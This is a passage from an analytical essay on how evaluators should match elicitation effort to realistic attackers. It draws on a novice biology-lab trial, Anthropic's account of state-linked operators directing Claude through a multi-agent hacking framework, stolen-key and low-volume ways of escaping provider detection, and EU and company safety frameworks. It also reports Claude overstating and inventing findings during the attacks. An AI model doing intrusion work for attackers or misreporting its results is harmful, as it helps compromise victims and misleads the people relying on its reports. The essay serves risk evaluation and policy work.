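All participants received four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups. The training covered how to write prompts, upload documents and images, and deal with false answers, but used no examples from the trial. Those with access to models then sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Their total use over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

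The heaviest user's total is 1.4% of the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for a single run of its 32-step hacking test, although tokens may not have been counted the same way in both. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, but they may not have used them more effectively, and people may also ask for more help when they are struggling.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A beginner could lose days to a wrong answer that an expert might catch in seconds.

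This happened in the cloning task. Before starting the practical work, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and choose a way to join them. They could do this on a computer, so it should have suited a language model. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right materials. Since only 12 completed the task, most seemed to have failed because they lacked practical skill.

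In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report a November 2026 reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, based on the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones.

| Stage of the cloning task | People in the language-model group | Share of the previous stage |
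|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Of the people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. The 41% may be too high for the rest of the group, because people who planned well may also have worked more carefully. If the 41% rate applied to all 60 who requested materials, about 25 would have succeeded, or 32% of the group instead of 16%.

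Better advice on cloning might still not have improved the primary endpoint much. Only about 14 people in the group produced the virus. Even if everyone had completed the cloning, at most 18% would have finished all three core tasks, unless participants used the time they saved to get better at producing the virus.

### Does the user's skill limit the harm?

The trial gives some reason to think so. Its participants had strong models without safety classifiers and a laboratory that a real novice would have had to set up, yet they gained far less than experts had expected from benchmark scores. METR reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. Trained scientists seem to face a similar limit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers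 use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

On this reading, evaluators predicting what novices will do should discount a model's best score heavily. They should discount it less for people with laboratory experience, because those people can ask better questions and recognise bad advice.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals may be relying too much on attackers' inexperience for protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. In the trial, more than half the internet group mastered cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

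The participants also had little time. Their 39 sessions added up to 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and the rules forbade them to study the subject between sessions. A determined person could spend a year on it, learn from other people and practise using the models. The language-model group was further along in most of the steps when the trial ended, so more time might have widened the gap, though the internet group could also have caught up. As METR points out, other people may need months to build tools that make a new model easier to use. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

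Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The older models also performed much worse with poor prompts. If newer models need less skill from the user, the gap between beginners' and experts' scores will shrink, perhaps without much change in experts' scores. In a hypothetical example, an old model answers 90% of experts' prompts and 55% of beginners' prompts correctly, while a new model answers 95% and 90%. Evaluators who write expert prompts would measure a gain of only five percentage points, even though beginners' scores rose by 35.

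Both readings can be right about different users and dates. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but poor evidence about 2026 models. No comparable laboratory trial of those newer models seems to have appeared yet. Evaluators could partly update the results by giving new models the questions that participants asked. This would show whether the advice had improved, but not whether a beginner could follow it or what the beginner would have asked next.

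Only another trial could test that, and trials are slow. Four leading models came out while this one was running. METR's article puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, similar to some biology benchmarks, and proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks used in between. The author considers the shortage of people who can run them a bigger obstacle than the cost.

Even a much larger effect on novices might not raise the overall risk in proportion. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit. An attacker would have to do more than complete the trial's tasks, and some of the risk comes from people who are already skilled. In its article, METR also calls for trials with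 teams of experts, but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the research is new.

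## An espionage campaign run with Claude

Experts are hard to recruit for a trial, but some skilled attackers use commercial AI models, and the companies that sell the models occasionally catch them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic labelled the attackers GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins.

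### How much of the work Claude did

The attackers built a framework that gave tasks to several copies of Claude, tracked the results and selected the next step. Claude mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted the data it collected. Human operators chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and what data to take. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

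In one example, finding and exploiting a flaw took one to four hours of Claude's time and two to ten minutes of a human operator's. In another, extracting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. If an operator spends ten minutes on a job for every four hours Claude works on it, one person could in principle supervise 24 such jobs at once.

Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gave Congress a lower estimate in December 2025. He thought Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator, according to the hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026).

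Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but the definition of work varies. The company's report applies the figure to tactical operations, while Graham applied it to the campaign's tasks and also to work that had previously required people. In the two timed examples, people account for only about 3% to 5% of the hours, if the shortest human times are paired with the shortest model times and the longest with the longest.

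Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which would not show any work the operators did elsewhere. It also found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams after the first break-ins. The percentage therefore describes the hands-on part of the attacks better than the whole operation. The Chalmers students' effort records had similar gaps.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which slowed them down. In a capture-the-flag test, the scoring system rejects a false answer at once, so the score can fail to reflect how much checking a real attacker would have to do.

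### What Anthropic had tested before release

Anthropic's report refers only to "Claude" and "Claude Code", without naming a model version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September, after Anthropic had detected the campaign, so the most likely candidates are Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and Opus 4.1, released in August. The group may have used several models.

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a fairly light evaluation, because the company considered Opus 4.1 an incremental improvement. Anthropic ran only some of its cyber tests, because its safety policy set no formal threshold for hacking ability. The table compares those tests with the campaign.

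| Part of the effort profile | GTG-1002 | Pre-release tests of Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Break into real organisations and take valuable data | Solve capture-the-flag challenges |
| Tools | Open-source hacking tools, a browser and a custom framework | Not listed in the card, which refers to the Claude 4 card for methods |
| Autonomy | Most hands-on work, with human approval at key points | Fully automated tests |
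| Human help | Choosing targets, checking results and approving steps | No expert red-teaming or trials with human users |
| Time | Tasks lasting hours, in campaigns that continued over several days | Not stated |
| Parallel runs | Several targets at once, through many accounts | 30 attempts per challenge; the card does not state whether they ran in parallel |
| Result | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets | 18 of 35 challenges solved at least once |

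The earlier tests of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were broader. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) describes work with Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, that ranged from single challenges to simulated networks. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* reports that Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 25. These tests covered many of the skills that GTG-1002 used and showed that Opus 4 had become much better at multi-step attacks.

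They also showed that Opus 4 had trouble sticking to a long plan when it met unexpected obstacles. GTG-1002's framework could compensate for this, because it stored the state of each attack outside the model and managed the moves between phases. A person also reviewed the results before the riskiest steps. Testers who left a model to work alone could therefore have mistaken this weakness for a limit on what attackers could do with it. But the framework may not explain the successful break-ins, since the attackers failed to breach most of their targets and Anthropic does not say why.

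The largest gap is in the number of targets. The Opus 4.1 card lists "significant parallelization by elite actors", a description that fits GTG-1002 well, among the threats that concern Anthropic. But the test it reports measures persistence on one target. A model that solves a challenge once in 20 attempts on average has a 79% chance of solving it at least once in 30, and one success earns full credit. This scoring is generous to the model, but it does not show how many companies one operator could attack in a week. Evaluators could measure that by having one person supervise many runs against different targets and counting the successes per hour of that person's time.

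Harder challenges would not measure how many targets one person can manage. Anthropic has since added benchmarks that test whether a model can find new vulnerabilities, but Graham testified that GTG-1002 used no fundamentally new techniques. Simulated network attacks, such as AISI's, test longer sequences of steps, but they don't measure the number of targets either.

None of this shows how much the group gained from using Claude. The group was well resourced and might have broken into some of the same organisations without AI. Measuring the gain would require a comparison group like the one in the trial with novices, which an incident report doesn't have.

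### Criticism of the evidence

Security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are details such as the attackers' tools and the computers they used. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that organisations that find the same details in their own records can infer that the same campaign has hit them too. Without these details, outsiders could not look for more victims or test Anthropic's account.

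BleepingComputer quoted one critic who expected no operational impact, because existing defences would probably detect open-source tools. Another, the researcher Daniel Card, called the report "marketing guff". Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that other researchers doubted that the attack had been as autonomous as Anthropic claimed.

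Anthropic also corrected its summary the day after publishing it. It had originally written that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack, and changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The corrected rate is still faster than a person could work, but the original was hundreds of times too high.

Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's technical questions and does not seem to have replied to the critics point by point. The closest thing to a reply is Graham's testimony to Congress. He said the company had shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI developers. He also said it blamed China because of the network the group used to hide its activity, the targets the group chose, and working hours that matched the Chinese workday, including lunch breaks and national holidays.

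Working hours are weak evidence of state sponsorship, because they would fit a private criminal group in China equally well. The network evidence may be stronger, but the public can't check it. For an effort profile, what the group did matters more than who it was, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account for that too.

The objection about open-source tools seems weaker. Defenders may recognise each tool, but familiar attacks become more dangerous when one person can run ten times as many. Anthropic stresses that the group's custom work connected ordinary tools rather than creating new ones.

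### A lone hacktivist and two students

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some of the attackers had far fewer resources than one would expect a state-sponsored group to have.

One of them, GTG-50029, was a single French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks in spring 2026. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the hacktivist broke into at least 14. That is a higher success rate than GTG-1002's, but the targets were different and may have been easier. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a paid AI service, so the computing power came through the key owners' accounts. A lone attacker who can steal compute may therefore have more of it than the first section's table assumes.

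The hacktivist also used a publicly available attack framework. Anthropic says such frameworks reproduce much of what GTG-1002 had built for itself, so a later attacker could skip much of that work. This does not mean that a beginner could have run the campaign, because the hacktivist built a custom scanning tool and so probably had more relevant skill than the novices in the laboratory trial.

The second group, GTG-10007, consisted of Chinese-speaking operators, two of whom Anthropic identified as undergraduates. They targeted about 50 organisations and also had Claude search security products for unknown flaws, work that continued while they were away. One of their automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month, and the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product in its own laboratory. An AI agent can keep searching after its operators lose interest,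 as the Chalmers students did, so evaluators who estimate an attacker's time from the number of people involved could greatly underestimate it.

### The attackers a provider does not see

A provider can report only the misuse it detects on its own service. GTG-1002 eventually triggered detection because it made so many requests over a sustained period. An attacker who made a few requests a day would probably be harder to notice, as would one using stolen keys, whose requests would appear to come from a legitimate customer. Someone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware sends the developer no requests.

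Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 noisy groups and 80 careful ones use a company's models, while another 50 run open-weight models privately. If the company detects half of the noisy groups and 5% of the careful ones, it will find 10 noisy groups and 4 careful ones. Noisy groups make up 71% of the known cases but only 13% of all 150 groups.

If the company knew its detection rates, it could divide its counts by them to recover the original 20 and 80, the same correction that importance sampling makes in software testing. This correction can't recover the 50 groups with private models, because their chance of detection is zero. The company is also unlikely to know its detection rates, since it would have to know how many groups it had missed.

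Graham told Congress that GTG-1002 "had to use our systems" because Anthropic's models were the state of the art, and that this was why Anthropic could detect the group. That advantage shrinks as open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 improve.

Detection also cuts campaigns short. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 within two weeks of its first confirmed offensive activity and banned the group's accounts over the following ten days. The case therefore covers less than four weeks of known attacks, so it isn't evidence of what the group would have achieved in six months.

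Publication introduces a bias in the other direction. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Published cases may therefore make the average detected attacker seem more capable than is true, while still leaving out the most careful attackers. An evaluator can treat a published case as proof that somebody has used a particular method and add that method to the tests, but the number of published cases is a poor guide to how common the method is.

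Investigators who examine victims' computers could provide a second, partly independent list. The two sources already overlap somewhat. Anthropic's 2026 report includes GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation, and notes that Microsoft had described one of its methods in July. With enough matches, researchers could try the capture–recapture method that Wohlin suggested for estimating the number of software faults. If a provider found 20 groups, investigators found 30, and ten appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 30 / 10, or 60.

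That estimate would be too low if the groups that avoid detection by providers are also good at hiding from their victims. Investigators would also have to recognise that an attacker had used AI, which may be difficult when the tools left behind are the same as those human attackers use.

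## Whose effort company rules and the EU code tell evaluators to match

Evaluators never see most attackers, so someone has to decide which ones a test should represent. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives part of the answer for the most advanced models on the European market. It dates from July 2025 and does not seem to have changed since. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission starts enforcement, with an extra year for older models.

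Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by following the Code's safety and security chapter. The chapter covers models that pose systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The experts who led the drafting expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under these rules, according to their statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

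### The standard in the EU code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires elicitation to be at least "state of the art", defined in its glossary as going beyond accepted best practice. Evaluators must also match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario, and the tools and scaffolding the model is likely to have in ordinary use. The Code's examples of elicitation include adjusting the computing power a model uses for each answer, connecting it to tools, fine-tuning it and improving its prompts.

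Which requirement is stricter depends on the attacker. State-of-the-art elicitation is more than a hobbyist could manage. But an intelligence service may have unpublished techniques, and evaluators required to match it may have no way of knowing whether they have succeeded.

Under the Code, each company writes its own risk scenarios and decides how many it needs and how detailed they should be. A company whose scenarios feature only lone novices therefore has to match only a novice's effort, though regulators could object that such scenarios don't meet the Code's requirement to be "appropriate".

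The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It also calls for giving evaluators enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

The rules on protecting models from theft describe the only attacker whose resources are given in numbers. Companies must defend their unreleased model weights against, among others, a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. The group spends several months and up to €1 million on one operation, and already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks.

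If evaluators had to match that group, 20 days would look short. Five evaluators working for 20 days would put in 100 person-days, while ten attackers working 20 days a month for four months would put in 800. If the attackers spent half their budget on chips at $4.50 an hour, the price Wei and colleagues used for an H100, they could buy more than 100,000 chip-hours, compared with the eight used by the attacker in that study. The Code does not require evaluators to assume this group, but a company could include it in a risk scenario and would then have a specific opponent to match.

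The Code also has no clear stopping rule. It tells companies to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", but a team could keep reducing that risk indefinitely and might still be finding improvements on its twentieth day.

A safety margin is supposed to cover any capability that the team misses. The margin must allow for under-elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments and improvements in capability after the test. The Code does not set the size of the margin, but a company's report to the regulator must describe its margins and state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The company could use this statement to name the attackers its result does not cover, such as anyone able to fine-tune the model.

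A company is exempt from hiring outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, create no materially different risk scenario, and have no known features that would materially increase the risk. Equal scores on short runs could be misleading, because AISI found that newer models gained more than older ones from large token budgets. A company that knew of such a difference could not properly rely on the short runs alone.

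### What the companies' own frameworks promise

Developers' safety frameworks describe the attacker in similarly general terms. Microsoft, in its February 2025 framework, extrapolates the resources used for elicitation to those available to the actors in its threat models. OpenAI, in its April 2025 framework, aims to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract, by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available scaffolds. Anthropic, in its October 2024 policy (since replaced), considered what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework referred instead to the systems people were likely to build with the model.

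None of these passages gives a figure for the attacker's money, staff or time, or a point at which elicitation should stop. Companies revise the documents often, so the 2024 and 2025 wording may no longer apply.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares 12 such frameworks. Reviewers from SaferAI scored each one on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company justifies that its elicitation is thorough enough to match what threat actors could do. Microsoft's framework is the one mentioned in the first section as connecting elicitation to threat actors' abilities.

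Across all 65 criteria, Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%. The reviewers point out that low scores may be natural in a young field. The scores are based on what companies had written down, so a company with a vague document may test more thoroughly than its score suggests.

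Vague wording matters more when a framework has legal force. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, although the reviewers find it unclear what would count as a violation. If a company promises to consider "realistic attackers", a court would struggle to decide whether five days of prompting was enough. It could much more easily check a promise to spend as much on elicitation as a ten-person group with €1 million.

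The reviewers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. A company that stated which attacker it assumed would find it harder to do this unnoticed, because readers could see if a later version replaced, for example, a ten-person group with a lone amateur.

Published test results more often describe the evaluators' techniques. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' reporting with the EU requirement. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes flexible token limits in the hacking tests and results over five attempts in some tests on chemical, biological and similar weapons. Those details help readers interpret the scores, but readers cannot learn from them which attackers would be limited to five attempts.

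### Matching the attacker

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could match its effort to that of a particular attacker. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The paper's template uses an inability argument, which tries to show that a model is not capable of causing unacceptable harm even without safeguards.

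The argument breaks a broad claim about cyber risk into narrower claims that evaluators can test. In the main example, the model must not make a "technical non-expert" as good as a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding or exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. Evaluators choose capture-the-flag challenges that resemble the real work, then set the pass mark by measuring or estimating how people at each level perform without the model.

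Limited elicitation may be enough when a risk involves unsophisticated attackers, but more capable attackers call for a thorough search with tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Matching effort to the attacker avoids assuming that a beginner has a professional's skill. The laboratory trial with novices supports this approach, since its participants gained much less from mid-2025 models than experts had predicted.

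Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest attacks. They reason that a model that cannot enable those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it can miss attackers who need a different kind of help. GTG-1002's operators used Claude mainly to carry out more attacks with familiar techniques, which a test of whether beginners could reach apprentice level would not have measured. Goemans and colleagues themselves call for a broader framework that covers larger and more frequent attacks.

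They also propose a stopping rule, at least for the most demanding standard of elicitation. Evaluators should keep revising prompts, scaffolds and training until they see no more spurious failures (failures at tasks the model is able to do) and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they should continue until no known approach would predictably produce a large improvement.

If diminishing returns were the only test for stopping, a team that had neglected a technique could stop too early, as in the growth curve example. The requirement about known approaches is better because it covers what other people have discovered. To keep up with those discoveries, evaluators would follow AI agent leaderboards, developer communities and new research papers.

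Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that people may have reasons to keep improvements secret, and that states may have better training data than evaluators, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities. A developer could fine-tune its model as well as possible on public data and still underestimate what a state could do with it. For both problems, Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the danger threshold low enough to leave room for error.

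### Outdoing the attacker

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluators assessing misuse have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. Evaluators' failure to find a capability does not make the model safe if an attacker can find it.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs who lack money and expertise, because evaluators have better access to the model. They are much less confident that evaluators can outdo states. States' abilities are also classified, so evaluators may not know what they have to beat.

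The advantage disappears if the attacker obtains the weights, so a company that relies on it must be able to protect the weights from every attacker its tests cover. If it tests against a state but can keep out only criminal groups, it should assume that the state can fine-tune the model too. For an open-weight model, evaluators and attackers start with the same access.

Barnett and Thiergart suggested that, as long as AI systems do not greatly exceed human abilities, a sophisticated attacker such as a state might find it easier to do the work directly than to spend a lot on eliciting it from a model. They added that this could change if a model made attacks cheaper or allowed large-scale automation. GTG-1002 was an early example of this, if Anthropic is right that a state sponsored it.

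They also expected that future models might need less scaffolding, so their capabilities might be easier to elicit. That would narrow the gap in skill between evaluators and attackers, but not necessarily the gap in money.

They argue more broadly that evaluations can establish only a lower bound on capability, because more training, a new scaffold or a different way of using the model could always succeed where earlier attempts failed. They conclude that failing to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it.

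The conclusion seems too strong for misuse if it covers every attacker. Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that evaluators assessing misuse need to consider only what humans can elicit, not everything the model could ever do. A failed search is also stronger evidence the more likely it was to succeed, as Kaur's calculation in the first section illustrates. Experts who could fine-tune the model would probably uncover in a month most of what a beginner with an ordinary account could do in a weekend. If they found nothing, that would be good evidence that the beginner would fail too, but only weak evidence that an intelligence service would.

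### Assuming the worst or leaving a margin

A developer could avoid choosing among attackers by assuming the worst one. OpenAI took roughly this approach when it fine-tuned its open-weight models to be as dangerous as it could make them. The approach makes the most sense when a release is irreversible. But nobody can check a worst-case claim unless the developer states the limits it assumed on money, data and time.

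The recommendation to lower the threshold starts from the opposite end. It accepts that the evaluators' result may be too low and tells the developer to act before the score reaches the dangerous level. If a score of T would be dangerous and attackers could improve on the evaluators' result by at most g points, the developer should act once

measured score ≥ T − g

Suppose a score of 60 would be dangerous and the evaluators get a model to score 40. A hobbyist could not improve on that, a criminal group could add 10 points, and a state could add 25.

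| Attacker | Possible gain, g | Score the attacker could reach | Score at which the developer should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Criminal group | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| State | 25 | 65 | 35 |

The model is below the danger level for the first two attackers and above it for the third. A developer worried only about criminals would release it, but one worried about states would not. Because g is the remaining headroom for a particular attacker, choosing a margin also means choosing whose effort counts.

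Nobody knows g in advance, and it can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart note that a better scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score on the buffer-overflow test described earlier from 5% to 71%. If the danger level were 60% and the developer allowed a generous margin of 50 points, it would act only at a score of 10% or higher, so it would have treated the model as safe based on the 5% score. To flag the model, it would have needed a margin of at least 55 points, which would also flag almost any other model that could do the task at all.

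Developers can reduce the margin they need by testing neglected techniques, similar to how padding the rare classes improved the bound for the reactor system. The margin then only has to cover what they still cannot test, such as a state's private data.

Safety frameworks often include a buffer for another purpose. Barnett and Thiergart say that Google DeepMind's framework and the first version of Anthropic's used one to allow for progress between evaluations, so that a warning sign would appear before the dangerous capability did. They doubt that the warning sign will always come first. Even if it does, a buffer meant to cover six months of further training cannot also cover today's gap between evaluators and attackers. For example, if progress could add 15 points and a better-resourced attacker 10, a developer needs a buffer of about 25 to allow for both.

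The four approaches suit different attackers. For beginners, matching their effort gives the most realistic estimate. Giving evaluators more access gives them their best chance of outdoing skilled attackers who have only ordinary accounts. Worst-case testing is the natural choice for open-weight models. Against states, developers will probably need a margin even if they also use the other approaches, because they can't observe a state's methods or obtain its data.

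### How often papers report their elicitation

Readers can judge whether a test matched an attacker's effort only if they know how the testers elicited the model's capabilities. *Frontier Lag*, which first appeared in May 2026, measured how often academic papers give this information. The September revision started from 112,303 records and identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding.

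Of the papers whose full text was available, 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation. Some models have an optional reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering. Of the full-text papers that tested such a model, 21.2% (111 of 524) stated whether the mode was on. Only 2.2% of the relevant abstracts did so. Yet 52.5% of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested.

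A paper that does not mention the reasoning mode may still have used it, so these figures measure reporting, not the quality of elicitation. The papers rarely concern dangerous capabilities. A language model extracted the data, and people checked a sample. The low rates are still plausible. *Frontier Lag* cites an earlier review of 159 medical papers in leading journals, of which 96.9% gave the model version, but only 49.1% gave the exact prompt and 6.3% reported whether the model could search the web.

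Several small omissions can add up. In one illustration from the audit, nine settings each retain 95% of a model's best performance. If their effects are independent, the model keeps 63% of its best performance overall, or 39% if each setting retains 90%. But a good choice on one setting can make up for a poor one on another, so the true loss could be smaller.

The audit proposes a 13-item checklist covering details such as the model version, evaluation date, reasoning effort, tools, scaffolding and prompting strategy. Readers could then see which configuration produced the score. To judge how much higher the score could go, they would also need to know how the evaluators found that configuration, how many others they tried and which attackers they had in mind.

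### What a usable declaration would contain

A declared effort profile should describe the attacker and the evaluators side by side. The table gives an invented example for a hacking test of a closed model. The example uses the EU code's ten-person group and fills in details the code leaves open.

| | Attacker the result should cover | What the evaluators did |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Ordinary accounts, no weights | A version that does not refuse, with fine-tuning |
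| People | Ten experienced hackers | Three hackers and two machine-learning engineers |
| Time | Four months | 20 working days |
| Compute | €300,000 | €100,000 |
| Data | Own tools and notes from past attacks | Public material |
| Techniques | Anything published, plus methods of their own | 400 attempts with new prompts, 40 with new tools, 6 fine-tuning runs |
| Human help during a run | An operator checks results and chooses the next step | None |
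| Reason for stopping | Success, or no money left | The deadline; the last 50 attempts added two points |

The evaluators have more access than the attacker but less time, compute and data. Doing only six fine-tuning runs would be a serious weakness if the attacker had the weights, but it matters less for a group that cannot fine-tune the model. The lack of human help is more worrying. The evaluators could fix that by having one of the hackers supervise some of the runs, which would probably teach them more than another 400 prompts.

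The declaration should also give the size of the safety margin and list which of these differences it covers. In this example, the evaluators might add 10 points for the attacker's extra time and private data, and explain why. A reader who thought the data were worth 20 points could then disagree with a specific assumption.

The AI Security Institute asks its researchers to report negative as well as positive results from elicitation, so that others do not repeat the same work.

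Since a result can go out of date, the declaration needs the exact model version, the date and a list of events that would require new tests. These could include theft of the weights, release of a much better scaffold or a sharp fall in the price of computing. The EU code already requires companies to tell the regulator when their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer apply, so they could include this list in a report they have to write anyway.

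Some of this information could help attackers. The Code lets companies remove sensitive details from their published summaries, while the regulator can ask for a full description of the evaluations. A public summary could give the number of attempts with each kind of technique and the reason for stopping, without revealing the prompts that worked.
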